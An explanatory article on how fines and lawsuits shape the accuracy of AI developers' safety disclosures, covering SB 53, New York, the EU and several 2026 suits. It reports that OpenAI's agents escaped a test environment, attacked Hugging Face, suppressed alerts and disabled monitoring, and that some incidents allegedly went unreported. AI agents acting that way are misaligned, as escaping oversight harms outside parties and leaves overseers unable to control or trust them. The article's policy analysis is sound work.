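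A $1 million penalty won't deter a false safety claim worth $10 million, even if the state is certain to discover it. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is only $200,000. A developer's main reason to be accurate is still the fear of losing customers, employees and investors.

### Duties in New York and Europe

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares them with California's. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said the attorney general could sue large developers for making false statements or failing to submit reports. The maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

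Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including why they consider the risks acceptable. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" when the Commission requests information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This rule covers answers to the Commission and doesn't make every error in a public system card punishable.

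### The White House accord

In September 2026 several large developers agreed with President Trump's administration to strengthen their internal oversight and accept independent audits. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* calls the agreement nonbinding and quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as saying that the companies would have to make their commitments more specific.

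The administration has since set deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone knows what standards the auditors will apply. Readers should find out what a developer's auditor examined before taking comfort from the appointment.

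### Lawsuits over safety claims

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the model had reached OpenAI's threshold for high cybersecurity risk, but that OpenAI didn't appear to have added the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Vague wording makes a violation harder to prove, which is a weakness of holding developers to rules they write themselves.

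A more serious case began in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, SB 53, considers its narrowness a mistake. For example, the law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though some other incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer, can count without either.

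California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other powers. His *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for information from OpenAI, and on November 16 he sued the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

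*California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaint states OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. The allegations are unproven, but if this one is right, the state's investigation answered a question that no public spot check could have. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports since the attack.

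The state's own documents are worth checking too, because its press release makes its case sound stronger than the complaint does. Rijo points out that the press release refers to at least 80 "cyber incidents", while the complaint counts more than 80 losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the total depends on what the court counts as one violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, but could owe far more if it counted every user who saw a misleading statement.

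Other plaintiffs also rely on general consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI in June over its safety claims, in a case where penalties can reach $10,000 per violation (PPC Land). In November, four private groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups couldn't have sued for SB 53's penalties, which only the attorney general can pursue.

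### How penalties affect disclosure

Penalizing errors may make developers publish less. Suppose a card makes 400 claims, 20 of them false, and each false claim has a 10% chance of bringing a $1 million fine. The developer can expect to pay $2 million. It could spend months checking its claims more carefully, or delete half of them in an afternoon and save about $1 million.

The California suit shows why a developer might worry about disclosing safety problems. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint refers to OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and to the company's published research on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Lawyers at other developers may now advise against publishing similar findings. But if OpenAI did report only 27 of more than 80 incidents, voluntary disclosure wasn't working very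 well either.

A regulator can give developers less reason to hide errors by protecting those that correct them promptly. Suppose a developer discovers a false statement that outsiders have a 20% chance of finding. If the fine is $1 million whether or not the developer admits the error, keeping quiet costs an average of $200,000 and admitting it costs $1 million. Waiving the fine for corrections made within 30 days of discovery would make admitting the error cheaper, as long as the embarrassment cost the developer less than $200,000.

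If every correction qualified for a waiver, a developer could exaggerate at launch, collect the sales and correct the card three weeks later. So the waiver should cover only honest mistakes, and the correction should be as prominent as the original claim. SB 53 already makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it doesn't say whether a developer may leave such a statement online after learning that it is false.

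Fining developers for silent changes to system cards would give them another reason to keep a changelog. The fine could be small, because silent changes are much easier to detect than false claims about internal records. Anyone can archive a public card and compare versions. SB 53 has a similar rule for safety frameworks, which requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. There is no such rule for corrections to system cards, and a good one would exempt changes to spelling and formatting.

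A required minimum of disclosure would limit how much developers could delete. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. They may include these in a system card. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. However, according to the legislature's analysis, the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so a developer might be able to comply with a few vague paragraphs.

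A more useful minimum disclosure would list every safety test the developer ran, with its number of questions, settings and result. Deleting a bad score would then itself be a violation. The requirement should be short enough to enforce, and developers should be free to publish more without being fined for every honest mistake in the extra material.

### Common misuses

One error of unknown direction in 60 claims is a weak reason to dismiss a developer's whole card. Under the original assumptions about authors, it raises the expected share of false insider-only claims from 9.7% to about 11%. People who already distrust the developer may still dismiss the card over a typo, and so ignore the other 399 claims, some of which may be admissions that hurt the developer.

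The opposite mistake is to trust a card because its arithmetic is correct. In the examples above, finding no errors in a sample of 60 claims changed none of the three decisions.

The 18.8% is the chance that a claim is false, not the chance that the model is dangerous. In the example about incident reviews, a false claim led to an accident 5% of the time, so the chance that the claim was false and led to an accident was about 0.9% (18.8% × 5%). The 18.8% also doesn't apply to the 100 claims nobody can test.

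Readers can easily count the same errors more than once. Suppose someone reads a newspaper article about the invented card's three errors and correctly raises the chance that a claim is false from 9.7% to 18.8%. If they read two more articles about the same errors and adjust the odds by the same factor each time, they will reach 33% and then 52%, although they have learned nothing new since the first article.
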